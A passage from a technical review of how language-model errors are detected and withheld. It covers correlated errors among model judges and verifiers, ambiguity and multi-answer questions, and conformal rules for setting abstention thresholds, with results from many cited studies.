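The format of the questions also matters, because multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to choose the right option by luck. When 52 models answered GPQA Diamond as multiple choice, at least one was right on each of 130 questions. Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for free responses. Every model failed on 10 of these (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. A panel of five models marked the free responses, so some of the ten failures could be marking errors.

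When models aren't given options to choose from, though, their wrong answers can also differ more, which makes them easier to detect. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives the strongest evidence of this. Four models from different developers each answered every question once. The table compares how often their most common answer was wrong with how often all four gave the same wrong answer.

| Test | Most common answer wrong | All four give the same wrong answer |
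|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 43.3% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 26.6% | 4.0% |
| GPQA | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.2% | 14.3% |

On the three mathematics tests, at least one model disagreed in the great majority of cases where the most common answer was wrong. A system that required all four models to agree would have accepted none of the 26 wrong answers on AIME.

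Liu attributes the high rate on MMLU-Pro to its questions typically having ten options, but random wrong answers should match more often on GPQA, which has only four. Part of the cause may be that some unanimous correct answers were marked wrong. The panel's most common answer was marked right on only 45.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions, whereas Chen measured one of the panel's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 85.0% on a sample from the same test.

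### How much more judges add

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Entailment models make the same judgement when they cluster answers. The reference answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people.

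If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their effective number of independent votes is

k/[1 + (k − 1)φ]

In the main test the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted for 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count for only 1/0.391, or 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. Althoubi similarly found that reasoning made one model's wrong answers more alike.

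All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items in the main test, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but they gave the same wrong answer on only 29, so disagreement among the judges revealed errors on the other 22.

People often disagreed about these items too, so some of the reference answers are debatable, but this does not explain the result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted for only 2.67 votes. When the judges compared pairs of responses with a known winner, they counted for 1.99.

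### Choosing a verifier from another family

Using a model from another developer, a common way to seek independent errors, made little difference in Kohli's panel. The average error correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

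Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, from five families. Their main comparison used probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. The table shows the results for the two kinds of probe.

| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
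|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Errors were less correlated across families, but false agreement barely changed. Two of the families contained only one model each, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the other three. For mass-mean probes, pairing across families reduced the formula's correlation term only from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, while the product of the error rates rose slightly from 4.9% to 5.1%. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether it crossed families.

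The models' text answers and the mass-mean probes had similar error correlations (0.25 and 0.28) when both accepted the same share of claims. The probes still had less false agreement (9.1% compared with 13.3%) because they were more accurate.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a clearer benefit from using a verifier from another model family. They tested 37 models on nine sets of questions, with one model writing a solution and another judging whether it was correct. They define verifier gain as the accuracy of the solutions the verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the solutions. For example, suppose 60% of the solutions are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of these and 30% of the wrong ones. The accepted solutions are 82% accurate, so the gain is 22 percentage points.

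For recent reasoning models, verifier gain was largest when a model judged solutions from another family, smaller when it judged those from other models in its own family, and very small when it judged its own. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

The two studies set the verifier different tasks, which may explain why their results differ. Neither model had written the claims that Gorbett and colleagues used. A verifier judging a solution from its own family may accept a faulty step because it would have written the same one. A model from another family is therefore a sensible default for checking generated answers, especially long reasoning, although its errors may still overlap heavily with those of the model being checked.

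The verifier must also have learned enough to detect a mistake. Gorbett and Jana found that on MMLU, cross-model perplexity worked about as well when the two models had similar accuracy as when the verifier was much more accurate. On TriviaQA, however, its average AUROC was 0.78 for pairs with a large difference in accuracy and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. A different training history seems to be enough on some multiple-choice questions, but checking a recalled fact requires a verifier that has learned that fact.

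### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring false agreement, where models agree on a wrong answer, normally requires knowing which answers are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues show that some of it can be detected without labels by looking for contradictions. They give two models a pair of opposing claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", exactly one of which must be true. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and a program can detect this without knowing which claim is false.

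The consistency floor is the share of pairs in which both models accept both the true claim and the false one. It is a lower bound on false agreement. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10%, and the floor is 6%.

The floor misses shared errors in which at least one model is consistent. In the other 4 pairs, both models might accept that 61 is larger than 72 and reject that it is smaller, so their answers contain no contradiction. Two models that share a misconception will often answer this way. If training makes models more consistent but not more accurate, the floor can fall to nearly zero while false agreement stays the same.

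No other label-free method can give a higher lower bound without further assumptions, because swapping the true and false claims in a pair would turn a correct agreement into a shared error but leave the models' answers unchanged.

In the experiments, the floor detected between 30% and 78% of false agreement in text answers, depending on the dataset, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes". Among the pairs of claims on which both models accepted the same claim, the share of agreements that were false reached 37% on one dataset for the median pair of models. Contradictions alone were enough to prove a share of up to 11%.

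A model's own uncertainty still helps identify false claims after the verifier agrees. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by the confidence of the less certain probe. This ranking separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.77 for logistic probes and 0.71 for mass-mean probes. Ranking by the more accurate probe's confidence alone did slightly better, but identifying that probe requires labels.

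### What agreement and disagreement prove

If a question has one right answer and two models give different answers, at least one must be wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that their shared answer is right. How strongly it supports that answer depends on how often the model acting as verifier agrees with right answers and how often it agrees with wrong ones.

Suppose the target model is right 90% of the time, and the verifier agrees with 95% of its right answers. The table shows the probability that the target's answer is wrong when the verifier agrees and when it disagrees.

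| Share of wrong answers the verifier agrees with | Wrong after agreement | Wrong after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |

If the verifier shares half of the target's errors instead of one in twenty, an answer they agree on is more than nine times as likely to be wrong. Disagreement is still a strong sign of error, raising the probability from 10% to 53%.

In experiments, answers were wrong less often when models agreed, but agreement did not rule out error. The majority answer of Kohli's nine judges was wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items and 36.9% of the others. Gorbett and Jana tested one pair of models on MMLU and found that cross-model perplexity was nine times higher when only the target model was wrong than its average in the other cases.

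Cross-model checks can therefore raise AUROC even when the models' errors are correlated. On answers that a model repeats every time, self-consistency has an AUROC of 0.5. Gorbett and colleagues found that the second probe exposed about 40% of the better probe's errors on average. If a verifier exposes 40% of the errors among these repeated answers and disagrees with 10% of the correct ones, the AUROC rises to 0.5 + (0.40 − 0.10)/2 = 0.65. This is a useful improvement, although the verifier still misses most of the errors.

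### Measuring what a verifier adds

The best test of a verifier is how many errors it detects among the answers that the system would otherwise accept. To measure this, a developer can collect questions with known answers, like those users will ask, and apply the target model's self-consistency check. Among the answers that pass, the developer measures how often the verifier disagrees with the wrong answers and how often with the right ones.

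Existing measures come close to showing what a second model adds to self-consistency. Gorbett and colleagues define coverage as the share of the better model's errors that a second model exposes, but this includes errors that self-consistency would already have caught. Verifier gain also includes these errors, and it does not show how many right answers the verifier rejects.

In the earlier example, the verifier exposed 36 of 48 consistent errors and rejected 60 of 600 right answers, which cut the error rate from 7.4% to 2.2%. If it had exposed only 19 of the errors (40%), the rate would have fallen only to 5.1%. Rejecting 60 right answers would then be worthwhile only if each wrong answer lost more than about 3.2 points, compared with 1.67 in the earlier example.

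Reliably measuring the share of consistent errors that the verifier exposes takes many labelled questions, because such errors are fairly rare. With 48 consistent errors, an estimate of 75% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 290 consistent errors, or about 6,000 questions at the rate in this example.

The labels should come from people or reliable reference works. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the key contained some of the same mistakes.

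## Questions with several right answers

Disagreement between two models shows an error only if the question has a single right answer. If one model names Paris as a European capital and another names Rome, both are right. When one model's answers vary, it may mean that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, that the question is ambiguous, or that the question has many valid answers. A system should abstain if the model lacks the knowledge and ask the user to clarify if the question is ambiguous, but it can answer if several answers are valid.

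### What each score should show

The table gives the expected behaviour of three scores in four situations. Cross-model disagreement here means the between-model term.

| Situation | Semantic entropy | Mutual information | Cross-model disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, known | Low | Low | Low, if the other model also knows it |
| Several valid answers, known | High, if the model varies its choice | Low, if the model doesn't copy the answer in the prompt | Low, if both models give the answers in the same proportions |
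| One answer, unknown, scattered guesses | High | High, if the model treats the answer in the prompt as evidence | High, if the models guess differently |
| One answer, confidently wrong | Low | Low | High, unless the other model shares the error |

Semantic entropy is equally high when a model picks among twenty capitals it knows and when it guesses among twenty possible birthdays. Mutual information is meant to distinguish these two cases. Neither measure detects errors that the model makes confidently.

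Cross-model disagreement can reveal a hallucination, but it may also raise a false alarm when a question has several valid answers. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are both correct, and one model answers "Paris" 80% of the time and "Rome" 20%, while another does the reverse. The between-model term is 0.193 nats, although neither model is ever wrong. Tomov and colleagues use an extreme version of this case in a proof, where each model always gives one valid answer that no other model gives. Their disagreement is then as high as it can be, yet the average of their distributions may match the true distribution exactly.

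Detecting scattered guesses requires the opposite assumption, because the between-model term is zero when two models guess evenly from the same twenty dates. The cross-distance is 0.95 in that case, but it is also 0.95 when both models choose evenly among twenty capitals. Summarization, where the gap between cross-distance and self-distance worked badly, has the same problem on a larger scale.

The valid answers a model can give often differ between models, so equal proportions are a strong assumption. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, and a model may be able to give only one of them. On AmbigQA, more capable models tended to be able to give more of the valid answers, but even the strongest could give far fewer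 than the dataset lists.

### Tests on AmbigQA and MAQA

MAQA is a set of 2,042 unambiguous questions that each have several right answers, such as the judges in the first season of a television show. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) asked models to list all the answers, then tested how well uncertainty scores predicted which were right. On questions of world knowledge, token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.682 across six open models, compared with 0.749 on similar questions with one answer. The AUROC for the consistency of five repeated responses, tested on a partly different group of models, fell less, from 0.810 to 0.788.

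Consistency probably still worked so well because the model had to give a full list. A model that has learned who all three judges are can give the same list every time, so the list works like a single right answer. A system could also ask for the full list when a question has a short, complete set of answers, but the result doesn't show that consistency works when the model gives only one of them.

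AmbigQA's multiple-answer questions are ambiguous. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC of token entropy fell from 0.810 on single-answer questions to 0.701 on MAQA's world-knowledge questions, but only from 0.786 on the single-answer part of AmbigQA to 0.762 on the multiple-answer part. Ambiguity need not produce a spread of answers because, as Yang and colleagues explain, a model usually interprets an ambiguous question in one way and gives one answer.

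Tomov and colleagues asked for one answer at a time and estimated how common each valid answer should be. They counted how often each answer appeared with the question's key words in English Wikipedia, and used an entailment model to check that the passages stated the fact. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, the estimates were 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. They added such estimates to 468 MAQA questions and 2,553 AmbigQA questions.

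The table averages their results over six models: three base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Each figure is the probability that a score correctly ranks two questions by how far the true distribution diverges from the model's. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance.

| Score | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mutual information, iterative prompting | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
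| Between-model term, three models | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

All three scores did well on TriviaQA but were close to chance on MAQA. Mutual information had no clear advantage on the questions it was supposed to handle better. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores ranked the models' errors in roughly the reverse order, because a wide spread of answers was closer to the truth.

This measure is stricter than a user needs. A model that answers "heat" 98% of the time and gives each of the other two correct answers 1% of the time is always right about the fire triangle. But the divergence of the Wikipedia proportions from the model's distribution is about 1.9 nats, which counts as a large error. The results show that the scores are poor at measuring distance from these proportions, but they may be better at detecting false answers.

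### Adding information about ambiguity

Staliūnaitė and colleagues directly tested how well six uncertainty scores detect wrong answers, and whether knowing that a question is ambiguous helps. They used Qwen3-14B (whose results on four scores appear earlier), Llama-3.1-8B, versions of both models trained to give more varied answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to handle ambiguity. The questions came from AmbigQA, TriviaQA and NCQA, a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence.

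The uncertainty scores predicted errors better when questions were unambiguous. For Llama on AmbigQA, the six scores together had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.722 on unambiguous questions and 0.504 on ambiguous ones. The researchers therefore trained a separate error predictor for each kind of question and combined the two outputs, using weights from either the dataset's labels or another model that estimated the probability that the question was ambiguous.

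The table shows the prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-14B.

| Dataset and score | No ambiguity information | Dataset labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, mutual information | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
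| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Predicted ambiguity often helped more than the ambiguity labels did. This is surprising if the benefit comes from knowing which questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The ambiguity predictor also uses other features of the answers, which may help predict errors directly. That would explain why the score for mutual information rose from 0.204 to 0.568 on TriviaQA with predicted ambiguity, even though the labels didn't improve it.

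The rows with all six scores are a fairer test, because the baseline already has most of those features. In those rows, the labels raised the ratio by 0.020 on AmbigQA and 0.001 on TriviaQA. For Llama on AmbigQA, the ratio rose from 0.632 to 0.651 with the labels and to 0.633 with predicted ambiguity. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty improved error detection, but only slightly once the system used several scores.

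The TriviaQA labels may also be too noisy to show the full benefit. A Qwen model assigned them, and the published accuracies imply that it marked nearly half of the questions as ambiguous, although the paper reports about 16%. The gains on NCQA are much larger because both "yes" and "no" count as right on its ambiguous questions, so a label of "ambiguous" is enough to show that the answer is right.

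Ambiguity is also hard to detect from variation in a model's answers. Each of the six scores, used alone on Llama's answers, identified ambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55. The model's internal activations did better, at 0.71 to 0.73, but closed commercial systems don't provide them.

### Clarifying the question first

Another approach is to remove the ambiguity and see how much of the spread remains. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a model write several clarifications C of a question, then answer each clarified version. The entropy of the pooled answers Y splits into two parts:

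H(Y) = I(Y;C) + average of H(Y|C)

They attribute the first part, the spread that clarification removes, to ambiguity. They treat the second part, the spread that remains, as a rough measure of missing knowledge. The same identity splits the entropy of several models' answers, with models in place of clarifications.

In the *Jungle Book* example, suppose each of the two clarifications names one of the two films. If the model always gives the right actor for each film, the total entropy is 0.693 nats and clarification removes all of it. If the model guesses evenly between the two actors for both films, the total entropy is the same but clarification removes none of it.

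Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, tried to identify why a model's answers varied before clarifying anything. A second model, o1-mini, read ten answers to each question and attributed their spread to ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. When the question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden and others Arthur Meighen, but both groups mentioned that the office changed hands in July. Counting answer clusters would discard this evidence that the question was ambiguous.

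The researchers then clarified the questions and measured how far the entropy of the answers fell. The table covers only questions on which the model was initially very uncertain.

| Dataset and model | Fall when the label was ambiguity | Fall when the label was missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama-3 8B | 37.1% | 24.3% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama-3 8B | 67.1% | 51.7% |
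| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 27.7% | 23.7% |

The order is as expected in every row, but clarification also removed much of the spread that o1-mini had attributed to missing knowledge. Some labels were probably wrong, and a clarification can give the model a useful hint. Nan and colleagues had no independent labels for the cause, so they could not measure how often the diagnosis was right. Entropy can also fall when the remaining answer is wrong.

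Diagnosing missing knowledge can still help a system choose what to do next. For uncertain physics questions from MMLU-Pro, the researchers asked o1-mini what knowledge was missing, searched the web for it and added a short passage to the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 72.2%, but Llama-3 8B's only from 28.3% to 34.8%. In a sample of questions that models still got wrong, most errors came from faulty logic or calculation.

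Rewriting a question can hide the ambiguity that a system is trying to measure. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* that a model has to choose a reading before it can paraphrase a question. In their tests on ambiguous questions about images, small edits to the original wording detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.637 for paraphrases. The objection applies less to methods that write a clarification for each reading, though these can still miss readings. The edits worked less well on AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage, where their AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.63 across three models.

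Tang and colleagues' method, CircleClar, adds a check on the clarifications. It prompts a model several times for all plausible answers, then has the model write a clarified question for each one. The model answers each clarified question repeatedly, and CircleClar keeps the original answer only if it comes back often enough. The number of answers kept then guides the choice between answering, asking the user and abstaining. In seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, CircleClar was better than the alternatives at recovering the valid answers within a model's knowledge. But a confident error can pass this check because the model will repeat the same wrong answer.

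A system that asks the user for clarification must also choose which phrase to ask about. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) divides the removable entropy among the phrases in the question. Each phrase's share is the entropy removed by clarifying it, averaged over every order in which a user could clarify the phrases. Suppose clarifying one phrase alone removes 0.6 nats, clarifying another alone removes 0.5, and clarifying both removes 0.7. The first phrase's share is (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4 nats and the second's is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3, so the system should ask about the first.

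Clarification cannot help with "Name a European capital", because the question is already clear. The theoretical argument for mutual information is strongest for questions like this.

### Testing the case for mutual information

Most benchmarks are a poor test of that argument because their questions have one right answer. For these questions, the divergence of the truth from the model's distribution is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If no answer has a probability above 0.5, this error is at least 0.693 nats. A wide spread therefore always means a large error, and there are no false alarms for mutual information to remove.

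The results on single-answer questions largely fit this explanation. Tomov and colleagues found almost equal performance on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that the ratio for mutual information reached 0.72 to 0.77 with three of the four models other than Qwen3-14B. Semantic entropy still did better than mutual information for the Llama model trained on varied answers, at 0.799 compared with 0.722.

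Mutual information also failed to outperform semantic entropy on AmbigQA and MAQA, and the choice of benchmark does not explain this. In the tests by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, mutual information did poorly on AmbigQA with all five models, including those for which it had worked on TriviaQA. These results are evidence against iterative prompting as a practical method, at least with models of this size, but weaker evidence against the underlying theory, because these models may copy answers they already know.

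A better dataset would use the same wording for questions with one valid answer and questions with several. The question could be "Name a child of this person", because some people have one child and others have five. Each question would need a complete list of valid answers. The model would give one name at a time, and a name would count as wrong only if it was not on the list. Researchers would also have to establish which names each model knows, or train a model on invented families to control exactly which names it learns.

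Researchers could then collect 500 right answers to questions with several valid names and 500 wrong answers to questions with only one, matching the two groups on semantic entropy so that its AUROC is about 0.5. An AUROC well above 0.5 for mutual information would show that it detects missing knowledge that the spread of answers does not measure. With 1,000 answers, the standard error would be about 0.02, small enough to detect even a modest advantage. Computing the cross-distance and the between-model term on the same answers would test whether comparisons with other models also separate the two groups.

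## Setting the threshold for abstention

The scores in the earlier sections only rank answers from least to most doubtful. To use a score for abstention, a system needs a threshold that separates the answers it gives from those it withholds. A developer could try several thresholds on labelled questions and keep the most permissive one whose error rate is within an acceptable limit. With few questions, though, that threshold may meet the limit only by chance. If 10% of a model's answers are wrong, a random sample of 20 contains no errors about 12% of the time.

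### Conformal abstention

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule that allows for this luck. The same four researchers worked on both this paper and the separate one on mutual information.

Their main score, the match count, is a form of self-consistency. In the experiments, the target model answers a question once at temperature 0 and ten more times at 0.9. Given the question, it then rates each of the ten answers from 0 to 10 for similarity to the first. The match count is the number of ratings above a cut-off. A high count indicates that the model is confident, so the system abstains when the count is below a threshold λ.

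Because the model receives the question, it could in principle treat "London" and "Paris" as matching answers to "Tell me a European capital", since both are right. This would avoid false alarms on questions with several right answers. But the prompts in the experiments only have the model judge whether answers are similar or mean the same thing, and it may reasonably answer no for London and Paris.

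The loss for a question is 1 if the system answers and is wrong. It is 0 if the system is right or abstains. Raising λ can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never increases the loss. The developer collects n calibration questions with known answers, computes the average loss L(λ) at each threshold, and chooses the lowest λ for which

[nL(λ) + 1]/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the limit on the error rate, and nL(λ) is the number of wrong answers the system does not withhold. With 199 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, nL(λ) plus one must be at most 10, so the rule allows 9 such answers. The table shows a hypothetical case.

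| Answer if match count is at least | Questions answered | Wrong answers | (Wrong answers + 1)/200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 5 | 3% |
| 9 | 80 | 9 | 5% |
| 8 | 100 | 15 | 8% |

The rule sets the threshold at 9. For a new question, it guarantees that

E[loss] ≤ α

The average is taken over both the new question and the choice of calibration questions. The guarantee requires all these questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, as when they are all drawn at random from the same source.

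The extra 1 in the rule stands for the new question, which the model might get wrong. Suppose we could add this question to the other 199 and choose the lowest threshold that leaves at most 10 errors among all 200. Any of the 200 is equally likely to be the new one, so its chance of being one of those errors is at most 10/200, or 5%. The actual rule leaves at most 9 errors among the 199, so there are at most 10 among the 200 even if the new answer is wrong. Its threshold is therefore at least as strict as the hypothetical one, and the new question is no more likely to be an error.

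With fewer than 19 calibration questions, the extra 1 alone exceeds a 5% limit and the system must abstain on everything.

An individual calibration set can still produce a threshold that is too permissive. With 199 questions, a 5% limit and no tied scores, the true error rate averages 5% across calibration sets but exceeds about 7.8% for one set in 20. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% can allow only 4 errors in the calibration set instead of 9. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested this stricter kind of rule.

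### What the limit covers

The 5% limit applies to errors as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. In the table, the system answers 80 of 199 questions and gets 9 wrong, so 11% of its answers are wrong. If a system answers 40% of questions, a 5% limit allows up to 12.5% of its answers to be wrong (0.05/0.40). If it answers 10%, up to half of its answers can be wrong.

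A user who sees only the answers could easily misunderstand a promise of "at most 5% errors". The limit better suits an operator who wants to cap the total number of false answers a service gives.

### Results with Gemini Pro

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the rule with Google's Gemini Pro on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 4,000 from Temporal Sequences, a dataset of questions about when a person could have done something, given their schedule for the day. They compared the match count with two other scores. The first, the expected match count, uses a single prompt asking how many of the ten samples agree with the main answer, and is the average of the possible replies weighted by their token probabilities. The second is the log-probability of the main answer.

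The table shows results with the largest calibration sets, which have 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA. The last three columns show the published error rate divided by the share of questions answered.

| Test and limit | Abstention, match count | Abstention, expected count | Abstention, log-probability | Wrong among answers, match count | Wrong among answers, expected count | Wrong among answers, log-probability |
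|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | 40.5% | 33.1% | 61.4% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 9.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | 11.2% | 11.7% | 21.9% | 7.3% | 9.3% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | 100% | 65.3% | 54.4% | none given | 20.5% | 13.6% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | 14.0% | 11.5% | 37.1% | 15.6% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Errors as a share of all questions stayed within the limit in every row. The match count did much better than log-probability on Temporal Sequences, where Gemini often wrote long answers whose total probability is a poor indicator of whether they are right.

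On TriviaQA with a 10% limit, however, the system abstained on every question when it used the match count. Even the answers that all ten samples matched included too many errors, and the match count could not separate the better ones because they all scored 10. With log-probability, which can rank those answers, the system answered 46% of the questions.

The correction for luck helped mainly with small calibration sets. With 20 TriviaQA calibration questions and a 10% limit, a log-probability threshold chosen without the correction gave errors on 14.0% of test questions on average, compared with 4.3% for the conformal rule. With 800 calibration questions, the rates were 6.6% and 6.2%.

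The guarantee covers only errors that the marking method detects. On Temporal Sequences, the researchers used Gemini itself to judge whether each answer matched the reference answer. After checking 100 answers by hand, they allowed for a true error rate up to 5 percentage points above the measured one. A 5% limit on the measured error rate could then mean a true error rate of up to 10%. For TriviaQA, which they marked by word overlap, the allowance was 1 point.

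### Using another score

Gemini both generated and compared the answers in these experiments, so the match count contains no evidence from other models. The proof requires only that each question has one score and that a stricter threshold never adds errors. A developer could therefore replace the match count with cross-model disagreement or mutual information, reversing the sign because high values of these measures indicate doubt. The guarantee would be the same, but the number of questions answered could change greatly.

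In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, if the 48 consistent errors and the 600 right answers all have zero entropy, no entropy threshold can separate them. A 3% error limit would then force the system to abstain on every question. Adding the verifier left 12 errors, or 1.2% of all questions, which is within the limit.

The developer must choose the score before calibration. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that any fixed combination of scores keeps this kind of guarantee if its weights come from separate data. Trying twenty scores on the calibration questions and keeping the one that permits the most answers would favour a score that did well on those questions by chance. *CopRoute* (2026), on routing questions among several models, warns similarly against choosing between conformal methods after calibration. For the two-stage rule that calls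 a verifier only on uncertain questions, a developer could fix two of the three thresholds in advance and calibrate only the third.

Combining scores from the same model may not help much. Kotte found that a learned combination of scores, none of which used a second model, raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average and never met a target that every individual score had missed.

### Combining scores under a false-alarm limit

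Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine scores without learning weights. Their calibration set contains only questions that the model answers correctly. For each score, they compute a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual the new question would be among these:

p = (1 + number of calibration questions with a score at least as high)/(1 + n)

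If 19 of 999 calibration questions have a semantic entropy at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02.

Flagging a question whenever any of four p-values is below 0.10 could flag up to 40% of correct answers. The method avoids this by sorting the K p-values and comparing the j-th smallest with

α/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) × j/K

The full version also divides by a factor slightly above 1 to allow for the limited size of the calibration set. For four scores and a 10% false-alarm limit, the cut-offs without this factor are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. P-values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.20 and 0.40 lead to a flag because the second is below 0.024, although the first is above 0.012. A flag therefore requires only one very unusual score or several moderately unusual ones.

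The table shows the share of hallucinations that each method detected at a 10% false-alarm rate, averaged over four open models. Spectral eigenvalue is a graded version of counting answer clusters, and alpha semantic entropy uses a different clustering method.

| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity (word overlap) | 44.3% | 61.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 81.0% | 53.3% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 85.0% | 65.7% |
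| Spectral eigenvalue | 86.4% | 64.4% |
| All four combined | 86.7% | 65.4% |

The combination was about as good as the best single score on each dataset. This is useful because the best score varied, and a developer may not know in advance which one it will be. Lexical similarity, for example, was the best score for two of the four models on CoQA but the worst for all four on TriviaQA.

Two features of the experiment make these results less impressive. The researchers adjusted the cut-offs to reach the 10% false-alarm rate, since 1,000 calibration questions were too few for a strong theoretical guarantee. They also counted a question as answered correctly only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers were close to the reference answer. A question the model got right 15 times out of 20 therefore counted as a hallucination, which favours scores that measure consistency.

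A false-alarm limit controls how many right answers the system withholds, but not how many wrong answers it gives. If a model gets 600 questions right and 400 wrong, a system with a 10% false-alarm rate still gives 540 of the right answers. If it catches 80% of the errors, it also gives 80 wrong answers, which are 13% of all the answers it gives. If it catches only half, it gives 200 wrong answers, or 27% of the total.

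### Limiting errors among the answers given

The most relevant guarantee for users is a limit on the share of answers that are wrong. This is harder to provide because a stricter threshold can raise that share by removing mostly right answers. In the ten-response ranking used earlier for the risk-coverage curve, 17% of answers are wrong when the system answers 60% of questions, but 50% are wrong when it answers 20%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) notes that the standard conformal rule can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases.

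Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, proposed choosing the most permissive threshold for which

(wrong answers + 1)/(answers given) ≤ α

This rule resembles the conformal abstention rule but divides by the number of answers instead of the number of questions. At a 5% limit, 80 answers can include at most 3 errors, so the threshold of 9 in the example would fail. On TriviaQA with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rule kept 71.9% of correct answers at a 5% limit, compared with 62.4% for a method based on exact confidence bounds.

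*LEC* also covers systems with two models. The first model answers if its uncertainty is below one threshold. Otherwise, the second model answers if its own uncertainty is below another threshold. If neither does, the system abstains. Calibrating each model separately led the system to exceed its overall error limit, so the method counts errors and answers across the whole system and chooses both thresholds together.

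On CommonsenseQA at a 5% limit, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model alone answered 20.3% of questions, and adding an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 33.9%. But Llama alone answered about 33.4%, so the pair's main advantage was that the smaller model handled half of the questions the pair answered. Llama takes over difficult questions and does not check Qwen's answers.

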